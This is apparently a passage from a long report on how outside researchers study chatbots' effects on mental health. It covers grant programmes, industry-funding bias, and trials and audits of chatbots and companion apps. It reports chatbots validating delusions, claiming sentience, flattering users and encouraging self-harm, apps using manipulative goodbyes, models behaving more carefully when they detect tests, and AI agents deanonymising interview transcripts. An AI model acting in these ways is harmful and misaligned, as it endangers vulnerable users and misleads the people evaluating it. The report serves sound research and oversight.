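The mental health programme was mostly about improving chatbots. OpenAI (2025) suggested nine topics, including slang that safeguards might miss, images linked to eating disorders, and support for people in grief. None of the nine was about whether regular use makes people lonelier or more dependent. Applicants could propose other topics, but they had less than three weeks to apply, and OpenAI wanted results that could inform its safety work.

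The $100,000 limit also ruled out most large trials. Paying $100 to each of the 981 people who finished OpenAI's joint trial with MIT would have cost $98,100, leaving almost nothing to pay the researchers.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025, updated January 2026) says the company received more than 1,000 applications. If every grant were for the maximum amount, only 20 applicants would receive one and about 98% would get nothing. With that many applicants, a company could choose researchers whose approach it liked and still fund only excellent work. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders would need to know who received the grants to check.

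The research questions in the programme for teenagers are better. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) invites studies of how outcomes vary with time spent using AI, and how AI affects friendships and family relationships. A $1 million grant could also pay for a serious study that follows teenagers over time.

OpenAI's ten criteria for choosing projects can conflict. They include "independence and credibility", but also how well the work complements OpenAI's internal research agenda, which the call does not describe. A proposal to repeat one of OpenAI's own studies to check the result might do well on independence but badly on fit with that agenda. OpenAI's own experts and advisers make the decision, and the company has not published how it weights the criteria.

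OpenAI may also give preference to research on ChatGPT. This is partly to its credit, since a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would steer researchers toward other products. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens three weeks before the call, and independent evidence about it would be very useful. However, the preference gives OpenAI a direct interest in the results, and it may draw researchers away from companion apps, which could be riskier for some teenagers.

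The winners must send OpenAI an update in the first three months of 2027, with early findings where appropriate. Public funders also ask for progress reports. Many winners will have little to report by then, because OpenAI was due to choose them by 13 November 2026 and researchers who study minors usually need ethics approval and parents' consent before they can start. Those who report unfavourable early findings will give the company time to prepare its response.

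Every grant recipient must also send OpenAI a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages recipients to publish their findings but does not require it. The call does not forbid publication, though recipients may have to sign an agreement whose terms are not public. The more likely problem is that researchers report a dull or awkward result to OpenAI but never publish it. OpenAI would then know the results of every study while the public saw only some of them. OpenAI could easily prevent this by posting all the final reports on its website.

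OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it had notified the winners of the mental health grants, but did not name them. As of early December, it did not appear to have named any winners of the grants for research on teenagers. Publishing a list would not be hard, since the separate OpenAI Foundation did so in October. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) named all 163 nonprofits that were to share $50 million for community projects. Recipients of those grants may use any company's products, or none.

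The network on children's safety has the best terms of the three. OpenAI committed the money when it signed a charter on AI and children at the Paris Peace Forum. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and the findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. OpenAI's contribution will support tools for measuring the risks and opportunities of AI for children. Who designs those tools matters because the choice of measure partly determines the result, but the announcement does not explain how the network will choose its researchers.

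### What happens when drug companies pay

No one has yet collected enough company-funded chatbot studies to compare them with independent ones. The best evidence on industry funding comes from medicine. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It reports the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27, for example, means that an outcome was 27% more common in industry-sponsored studies.

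| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The difference is substantial, but sponsorship is far from a guarantee of a favorable result. Results and conclusions also agreed less often in sponsored studies, which suggests that some of the bias comes from how researchers describe their findings.

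The standard checks for bias could not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well on these checks as other studies, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). The bias may come from decisions that the checks do not cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Some of the difference could also arise without bias, if companies mostly pay for large trials of products that already look promising.

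Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found the same pattern in more recent trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for typical trials, because the study covered only highly cited ones and doctors tend to cite trials of treatments that work.

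The comparison with chatbots only partly holds. Drug companies often design and run trials themselves, whereas OpenAI's grantees propose their own designs and gather their own data, which should reduce the bias. But drug researchers usually have to register their trials and satisfy a regulator, so they have less room to choose an outcome that favours the product than someone studying chatbots and teenagers' friendships. The evidence is also weakest on harms, which matter most for chatbots. The estimated range there is so wide that sponsored studies could be much more likely than other studies to favour the product, or less likely.

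### The tobacco industry's research council

Tobacco is the extreme case of industry-funded research. In 1954, the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies and the public relations executive John W. Hill set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Hill had persuaded them that funding science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The companies used the research to maintain doubt about whether smoking caused disease.

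The council could help the industry without faking results. Much of the work it paid for was respectable biology with little bearing on whether cigarettes kill people, and it let the industry claim for decades that scientists were still studying the question. The council closed only after a 1998 legal settlement with American states required it to. In 2006 a court barred the companies from re-creating it, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts.

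Research by the tobacco industry's own scientists was more openly one-sided. Tobacco in Australia describes a 2017 review of papers on tobacco in a toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76% reached conclusions that served the industry and none reached unfavourable ones. Several medical journals now refuse any research the industry has funded.

Equating OpenAI's grants with the tobacco companies' research funding would be unfair. The tobacco companies funded research to defend a product they knew to be deadly, and no comparable evidence exists about OpenAI. Chatbots also have real benefits, so a study that finds some is not suspicious in itself. In its call for research on teenagers, OpenAI also asks directly about effects that could embarrass it.

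The tobacco case is still a useful warning against judging a grant programme by its individual papers, because the council funded plenty of sound research. A better test is whether the programme as a whole funds the studies most likely to find harm. For chatbots, these would include long trials with a group that does not use AI, and studies of people who are already very lonely or unwell. If OpenAI's grant winners turn out to be working mostly on tone and slang, the programme will have failed this test, however good their work is.

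### Ways to separate money from control

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has taken money from car makers for more than 40 years without letting them choose the research. In 1977, Congress required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other. In a 2022 paper, *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Daniel Greenbaum, then HEI's president, called the result "dueling, defensive science". The companies and the EPA founded the institute in 1980 and share its core costs equally.

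The sponsors approve HEI's board and suggest priorities for its five-year plans. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. One committee chooses the projects through open competition, and the other, which has no part in the studies, reviews the results. HEI publishes all the results, and researchers can also publish in journals without its permission. HEI takes no position on policy, so that nobody can say its later studies defend one.

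HEI's record suggests that these rules work. In the late 1990s, the EPA, industry and Congress asked it to reanalyse two important studies behind a proposed limit on fine particles. HEI obtained the full data and confirmed the original conclusions. Later, at its sponsors' urging, it funded three teams to study very low levels of pollution among about 100 million people in the United States, Canada and Europe. The teams found links with ill health even at those levels, a result the car makers probably did not want.

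HEI's independence made its research somewhat slower and less relevant, at least early on. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that HEI had completed only four of its 49 projects after six years, though it expected to report on 28 more by the end of that year. The EPA considered at least 44% of the research highly relevant to current policy, but the rest may not have been. Six years would be too long to wait for research on chatbots, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a single year. To work faster, an institute studying chatbots would need researchers on standby and participants who had already agreed to take part. HEI has since become more flexible, adding studies of COVID-19 that were not in its plan.

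A chatbot institute need not be very expensive. The EPA gave HEI $25 million for 2015–2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If companies matched that, the institute would have around $10 million a year, slightly more than OpenAI has promised across its three programmes.

Relying on government money also has risks. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 54% (McGuire, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2025, *EPA Proposes Significant Budget Reduction for Fiscal Year 2026*). Congress largely avoided the cuts, but such uncertainty makes it hard for a research institute to plan a ten-year study.

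Gary Ruskin, whose group U.S. Right to Know investigates the food and chemical industries, told the National Academies workshop that a body like HEI would be a non-starter in those fields. He said that Coca-Cola and other food companies had used such partnerships to manage the debate and weaken public policy. This is a reasonable worry about AI companies too. HEI had two advantages that a purely voluntary institute would lack: the law already required car makers to do the research, and the regulator was an equal partner.

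Pooled funds are simpler. Several companies contribute to one fund, and an independent committee awards the grants, so no researcher owes anything to a particular company. But companies can leave. Lisa Bero, an expert on research bias, told the National Academies that two institutions where she had worked tried this and the companies withdrew their money, presumably because they got neither recognition nor influence. Sah described a hospital that undid the benefit of its pool by telling doctors which companies had funded them and making them write thank-you notes.

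A levy prevents companies from withdrawing their funding, because the law requires them to pay. Britain replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a levy in 2025, and part of the money goes to research. A levy of 0.1% on the revenue of a chatbot company that takes in $20 billion a year would raise $20 million a year. But passing a law takes time, and companies will lobby over the rate. Researchers funded this way may also choose questions that matter less to the people who design chatbots, and the levy doesn't give researchers access to usage data.

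### Taking the money when there is little else

Academics who want to study chatbots now can't wait for a levy. The thousand applications for OpenAI's mental health grants suggest that many have ideas but too little money. Public funders support related work. The US National Science Foundation gave $20 million to an institute led by Brown University (2025), more than twice the total of OpenAI's three programmes. But the institute's main purpose is to develop better AI assistants, not to study how existing ones affect people.

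When a study wouldn't happen without a company's money, the money will often do more good than harm. A well-designed trial that follows teenagers for a year would be valuable even if OpenAI paid for it, and readers could allow for the conflict of interest. Refusing the money would also leave more of the research to the companies' own staff.

Researchers can protect themselves by insisting on a contract that lets them publish without the company's approval, and by registering their study plans before they begin. They should own their data and, ideally, have an independent statistician check the analysis. A company that wants credible results has little reason to refuse any of this.

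These precautions protect individual studies better than the field as a whole. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that researchers with six or more social media papers in the leading journals almost always had industry ties, as did about a third of the academics who edited such papers. If the same thing happens with chatbots, it will be hard to find an experienced reviewer who has never taken a company's money. Public funders could help prevent this fairly cheaply by supporting a few research groups that agree not to take company money.

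## What academics have found without company data

Academics who take no money or data from AI companies ask users for their chat logs, collect accounts from families, test products from the outside, simulate users with AI models, or run experiments on volunteers. They have learned a lot about how chatbots talk to vulnerable people, but less about how those conversations affect them.

### Chat logs from 19 users

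In data donation, users give researchers their own chat logs without needing the company's agreement. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from a chatbot. The Stanford-led team recruited participants between September 2025 and January 2026 through a public survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI has harmed them. One of the users had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

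The logs contained 391,562 messages, far too many to read in full. The researchers read samples, listed the kinds of message that seemed important, and settled on 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot implying that it is conscious. They then used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check the messages against the codes. It classified 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they ascribed great significance to the user or the user's ideas.

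The chatbots responded inconsistently in a crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (At one point the paper gives the last figure as 17%, probably by confusing it with the figure for discouragement.)

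These percentages come from very few messages. The 9.9% is about seven messages, and several could be from the same person. But the researchers were more open about their tool's mistakes than OpenAI has been about its classifiers' mistakes. Two of them read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They agreed with Gemini on 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. They could check only a small sample of the unflagged messages, so they don't know how many cases Gemini missed.

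The study cannot show that flattery caused the delusions. The team left out logs without signs of delusion, so it had no comparison group and couldn't tell whether chatbots flatter deluded users more than other people. Moore and colleagues also found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The chatbot's declarations of love may have kept people talking, but people who have fallen in love with a chatbot would probably talk to it for longer anyway.

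### Reports from users and their families

The Human Line Project also collected a much larger set of cases through its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that the project received between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Two clinicians coded each report, and a third settled any disagreements.

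The clinicians found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Of all the reports, more than half described social isolation, a third described a relationship breakdown, and a sixth described the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide.

People who wrote about someone else were 54 percentage points more likely than users to report isolation and 38 points more likely to report loss of insight. Someone with a delusion may not recognise it, so users' own accounts probably leave out some of the harm. Families may also be more likely to write in about the worst cases. The wording of the form matters too, because relatives were given a direct question about isolation but none about earlier psychiatric diagnoses. The missing question may be why only 8.9% of their reports mentioned an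 earlier diagnosis, compared with 54.7% of users' reports.

In most of the 86 reports with a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. This fits the theory that OpenAI's sycophantic update in April, or the memory feature it introduced that month, made delusions more common. But the form opened in August, and people tend to report recent events. ChatGPT was also gaining users, and the press had begun to cover such cases.

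Nobody verified the reports, and they came only from people who chose to report harm, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is. They are more like doctors' reports of a drug's suspected side effects, which can help a regulator decide what to investigate. One author runs the support group and two have OpenAI funding for unrelated research, so conflicts of interest could have led them to overstate or understate the harm. The reports also do not independently confirm the Stanford study, because both relied on the same support group and some people may appear in both.

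### A test built on public conversations

Researchers can also study conversations that are already public. WildChat is a large collection of chats with ChatGPT from people who got free access to the chatbot if they agreed to have their conversations collected anonymously. The public version contains 3.2 million user messages, including 1.4 million in English. It leaves out conversations flagged as toxic and those apparently written by children, so it is a poor source on some of the harms that worry people most.

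In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used WildChat to test whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. They wrote a code of conduct that tells chatbots not to claim feelings, flatter users or present themselves as a replacement for human company, and to say that they are AI if a user seems to be treating them as a person. They searched WildChat for opening messages that had led ChatGPT to break these rules, and had AI models rewrite other messages to make a violation more likely. The test has 969 messages and 3,147 checks, each for whether a reply breaks a particular rule.

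Researchers tested 26 models from six companies. Grok 4.7, which xAI released in September 2026, did best, breaking the rules in 13.8% of checks. Grok 3, released 19 months earlier, broke them in 67.3%. The violation rate was 19.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though both are more capable than Grok 4.7 on general tests. The Chinese open models DeepSeek and Qwen stayed at around 60%. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference, so these violations do not seem to come from a lack of reasoning.

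The percentages do not represent everyday use, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that older models had handled badly. This selection may also exaggerate the progress of companies whose models they used to choose the messages, as it did in OpenAI's own tests. It does not explain Grok's improvement, because they did not use Grok for this.

Companies could also have trained their newest models on the test, because most of it became public in May 2026. But the researchers kept 229 longer conversations private, and the results on these are good evidence that the improvement is real. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still had the lowest rates, at 20.1% and 24.0%.

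It is less certain that every violation matters. A chatbot breaks the code if it uses "we" in a way that suggests it is human, which may irritate some readers but seems unlikely to hurt many. It is more serious when a chatbot doesn't tell a confused person that they are talking to a machine, and even Grok 4.7 failed to do so in 53.1% of the relevant checks. Attorneys involved in lawsuits over chatbots also contributed to the code.

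### What companion apps say when users leave

AI companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond when someone says goodbye. The researchers had an AI model, GPT-4o, play the user for four exchanges, then sent one of several farewells, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers checked the responses for manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret to make them stay.

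| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish average 37.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which suggests that a companion app does not have to try to keep users from leaving. The researchers also analysed 20,810 conversations from Flourish's users. The company presumably supplied those data, so Flourish may have had a closer relationship with the researchers than the other apps did.

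The researchers then tested whether these tactics keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite reply or a manipulative one. After the polite reply, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Hinting at something left unsaid worked best, keeping people for 98 seconds and prompting 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the polite reply did.

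The paper's headline finding of up to 14 times more engagement therefore seems to refer to messages. The extra time was less than a minute and a half. In a sample of people who replied to a manipulative message, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave. People stayed mostly out of curiosity, annoyance or politeness, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed for enjoyment. They had also only just started using the chatbot. Someone who had talked to it every night for a year might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the manipulative messages.

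An audit can show what an app says but not why. A company may have trained its chatbot to delay users, or the chatbot may have picked up clinging behaviour from romantic fiction and role-play. Only the company's internal messages and experiments could show which happened. The effect on the user is the same either way, though the company's intentions may matter in court.

### Simulated users

Some researchers use AI models to simulate people in crisis, to avoid putting real people at risk. For *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 fictional people from the details of 40 real cases. Each simulated user talked to a chatbot for 16 turns and gradually became more distressed, until they mentioned harming themselves or someone else. The researchers ran one version in which the user was only distressed, and another in which the user was equally distressed but also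 had a delusion, such as believing the AI was a god.

Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the delusion, which is very hard to do with real chats. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies, while three small open models did so in 53–61%. During the final crisis, one of these three, OLMo 3, urged the user to seek help at least once in 66% of conversations where the user was only distressed, but in 22% of those where the user was also deluded.

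When the researchers told the weaker models to assess users' distress before replying, the models recognised it almost as often in deluded users as in others. But they still went along with the delusion, and the longer they had done so, the less likely they were to suggest help. A company that tested only whether its chatbot recognises distress could easily miss this fault.

Telling the models to look for delusions and giving them advice on how to reply made them less likely to endorse the delusions. But the models didn't detect delusions reliably. Among the small models, OLMo 3 missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama 3.1 wrongly flagged as delusional 62% of the messages from people who were only distressed.

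The simulated users also got worse on a fixed schedule, whatever the chatbot said, so the experiment can show how a chatbot responds to a crisis but not whether a better reply would have prevented it.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), by researchers at MIT, covers addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The researchers started with 18 real cases, including that of a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment who set off to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a real woman, and died after a fall on the way. From these cases, they generated more than 2,000 scenarios in which an AI model played the user. A colleague with a background in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility, and another AI model sorted all the conversations into types of harm.

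In *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the MIT researchers, described the work to Wong as a first step in the absence of better data. That seems fair. The simulations can suggest which situations to examine, but AI models produced both sides of the conversations and judged the results. A mistake these models share, such as expecting depressed people to write more openly than they do, could affect every stage.

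### Trials on people

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder in precise steps. The warmest version claimed feelings and acted like a friend, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

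At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm version were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers consider this pattern a possible early sign of dependence, though it is a long way from addiction. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show the pattern.

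Warmth did not measurably improve wellbeing. The difference in emotional health between people who used warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.05. This rules out much smaller effects than OpenAI's joint trial with MIT could detect. Conversations about personal matters left people slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than conversations about politics. Neither result shows what would have happened without a chatbot. The study included 1,506 people who used it only once, but the researchers did not assign them to that group at random.

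Flattery may affect people's relationships more than warmth does. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five pre-registered studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week experiment. By the end of the experiment, people were almost as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. When offered a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

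Other trials tested whether a chatbot can relieve loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-term university students in Canada each spent two weeks texting another student, texting a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. One plausible reason, which the psychologist Nicholas Epley suggested to Fortune (2026), is that a chatbot does not make people feel known. But new students are surrounded by possible friends, so the result may not apply to people who have no one to text, such as some housebound widowers.

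Some trials are more encouraging. De Freitas and colleagues describe earlier work in which conversations with an AI companion reduced loneliness because people felt heard. Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Its comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the benefit could have come from simply receiving attention. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats the evidence for therapy chatbots that follow a structured programme as stronger than the evidence for companion chatbots.

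The 21-day trial of 183 people described earlier used Replika as the companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports daily checks that participants were doing their assigned task. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. Critics of the companies rarely mention this result, though it concerns people who were told to use a companion, not people who sought one out.

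The trial by Zhao and colleagues, who had ChatGPT users give up AI, may come closest to measuring the effect of everyday use. People who stopped for two weeks socialised more and did not spend less time working, so the extra socialising didn't seem to replace work. In their written answers, 7.7% mentioned asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

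| Trial | Participants | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | Used a warmer or colder chatbot for four weeks | Warmth increased attachment but not wellbeing |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | American adults | Used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks | Less satisfaction with real social life |
| UBC | 296 new students | Texted a student or a chatbot, or kept a journal, for two weeks | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
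| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people | Used Replika or played word games for three weeks | No overall effect on loneliness |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | Gave up AI for two weeks or one day | Slightly less loneliness after two weeks, but no change in mood |

These trials suggest that using a chatbot for a few weeks has little effect on most people's mood, and that a warm or flattering chatbot can make people more attached without making them happier. None of the trials lasted longer than four weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that using chatbots for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. However, only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for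 this statistically, but the adjustment can't fully make up for the missing responses.

### What outsiders add

Academics can ask questions whose answers a company might not want. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preference for a warm chatbot faded over four weeks while their attachment to it remained, which shows why a quick test of users' approval, like OpenAI's in April 2025, can mislead. OpenAI could have run a similar experiment with far more people, and may have done so privately, but it has not published one.

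Outsiders can also compare companies, which is not possible with the figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Huang and colleagues sent the same messages to models from six companies, and De Freitas and colleagues sent the same goodbyes to six apps. The apps' rates ranged from zero to 59%, a difference no company could have reported from its own data. Such rankings also put pressure on the companies that rank lowest.

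Academics also usually publish more of their methods. Moore and colleagues released their codes and software, so another team could apply them to other logs or argue that a definition is wrong. Readers could also catch the inconsistent figures in their paper and in the paper by De Freitas and colleagues because both give enough detail to compare the numbers.

Clinical expertise gives academics a limited advantage because companies also consult clinicians. Psychiatrists helped design the Stanford codes and read the 185 reports, but more than 170 clinicians have advised OpenAI. Still, clinicians working outside a company can define the harm themselves and publish their disagreements without needing the company's permission.

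### The faults of academic research

A company might publish the best of five studies, but universities can produce the same distortion without anyone hiding anything. Suppose that 20 teams each test a harmless chatbot, and each has a 5% chance of finding harm by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

A team that finds harm will find it easier to get into a good journal and the newspapers than teams that find nothing, and an alarming result can help an academic's career. The errors in academics' papers also deserve suspicion. De Freitas and colleagues put the higher of two conflicting figures in their abstract. Moore and colleagues say in their introduction that more than 80% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, but the caption of their own chart says more than 70%. These may be innocent slips or different ways of averaging, but both papers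 put the more alarming number where more people will read it.

Several of these researchers have also published less alarming results. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on wellbeing, and Zhao and colleagues found no effect of giving up AI on mood. De Freitas's team has published evidence both that AI companions ease loneliness and that they manipulate people.

Small and uneven samples are a more common problem. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations but found one of 0.1. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, a statistically significant result tends to overstate it, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group less than $6. The researchers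 also changed their main analysis from the one they had registered, though they disclosed this and their checks gave similar results. Another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies heavily on it.

Combining small studies does not always give a clear answer. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials that measured loneliness, with 190 people in total. It found no significant effect, but the plausible range ran from an enormous benefit to a large harm. It would therefore be misleading to cite this result as evidence that such products do no harm or that they do no good.

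Academic findings also go out of date quickly. In the Stanford logs, 81% of chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since removed from ChatGPT. De Freitas's study of loneliness appeared in a journal in 2026 but tested a companion that ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Researchers can publish sooner by releasing papers before peer review, as most of those in this section did, but peer review might have caught some of the mistakes. Automated tests are easier to keep current than trials. Huang and colleagues added four models within weeks of their release in September 2026, while the models used at the start of a year-long trial would be gone by its end.

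Results from an old model can still matter if newer models behave similarly. Kirk and colleagues measured the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the moderately warm version of Llama 3.1 that had produced the most attachment in their trial, so their findings are more relevant than the model's age suggests.

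A different doubt is that simulated users may not write like people. Aquilina and colleagues admit that their simulated users' messages are more stylised than real ones. Huang and colleagues checked their AI-rewritten messages by asking seven people to pick the real message from each pair. For the rewrites used in the test, the judges chose correctly only 29% of the time. The researchers took this to mean that people couldn't tell the two apart, but guessing would have given 50%. The judges apparently could see a difference and thought the AI's messages looked more human.

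Chatbots may also detect that they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model may behave more carefully when it detects signs of a test, so its scores with simulated users may overstate how carefully it behaves with real users. Tests that use real messages reduce this problem, and companies can check for it by comparing test results with the model's behaviour in live conversations.

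### When independent researchers disagree

Independent researchers do not always agree, as the long dispute over social media and teenagers' mental health shows. In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers. They found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in wellbeing, and concluded that this was too little to justify changing policy. In 2022, Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data. They separated social media from television and other screens, and girls from boys, and found links several times stronger.

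Both analyses were defensible. If social media harms girls while television harms nobody, averaging the effects of the two will hide the harm. But researchers who keep dividing the data into smaller groups will eventually find an alarming result by chance. The two sides also disagreed about how large an effect must be to matter. A change too small to notice in one teenager can still mean thousands of extra cases of depression in a large country.

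Researchers also disagree about what experiments show. In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments on social media and found an average effect close to zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that many of them had asked people to give up social media for only a few days, when they might be missing it. When they separated the experiments by length, the longer ones tended to show a benefit from quitting. Ferguson and other researchers did not accept this. The same dispute could easily arise over chatbots, since a one-week trial and a one-year trial may give opposite results.

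Both sides in the social media dispute also had to rely heavily on teenagers' own estimates of how long they spent online. In 2021, Douglas Parry and colleagues compared people's estimates of their media use with automatic records and found a correlation of only about 0.4. The companies had much more accurate records, but the researchers could not use them.

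## Ways to share usage data while protecting users

Chatbot researchers may not have to rely on people's own estimates of their chatbot use, because other fields have found ways for outsiders to study sensitive records. Drug regulators search insurers' files without collecting them, and geneticists analyse volunteers' health data on computers they do not control. These methods were not designed for conversations, which are harder to anonymise than almost any other record.

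### What researchers need

The researchers the Center for Humane Technology consulted want transcripts that follow one anonymous user across many sessions, and they want to relate them to the user's age, health or loneliness. The records would need to include the exact model version and the features switched on at the time.

Academics have linked chat logs to survey answers on a small scale. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of people who use role-play companions, collected chat logs with consent and repeatedly surveyed the same people about depression, loneliness and social anxiety. The researchers used random identifiers instead of names to match the answers to the logs. Every such link makes the data more informative but also adds a detail that could help someone identify the user.

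### Why removing names is not enough

Privacy researchers have known for decades that a few ordinary facts can identify a person. In early work, Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Until recently, identifying someone from free text usually took a skilled investigator hours, but AI models can now do it in minutes.

Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing identifying details. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent with web search the transcripts of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Judging by the team's manual checks, the agent named nine correctly and two incorrectly. Similar searches on social media profiles cost $1 to $4 per person. An earlier attempt, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*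 (2026), had matched six of 24 transcripts to the interviewees' publications.

Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish descriptions of their work. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Wen and Li then created 822 artificial interviews based on real people, so that they would know the right answers. After they masked names, places and organisations, at least one AI model still identified 85.3% of a sample of the transcripts that models had identified before. The people behind these transcripts had advertised themselves on Reddit and had web pages, so the figure is too high for the general public. But it shows that masking names does little to protect someone who is already identifiable.

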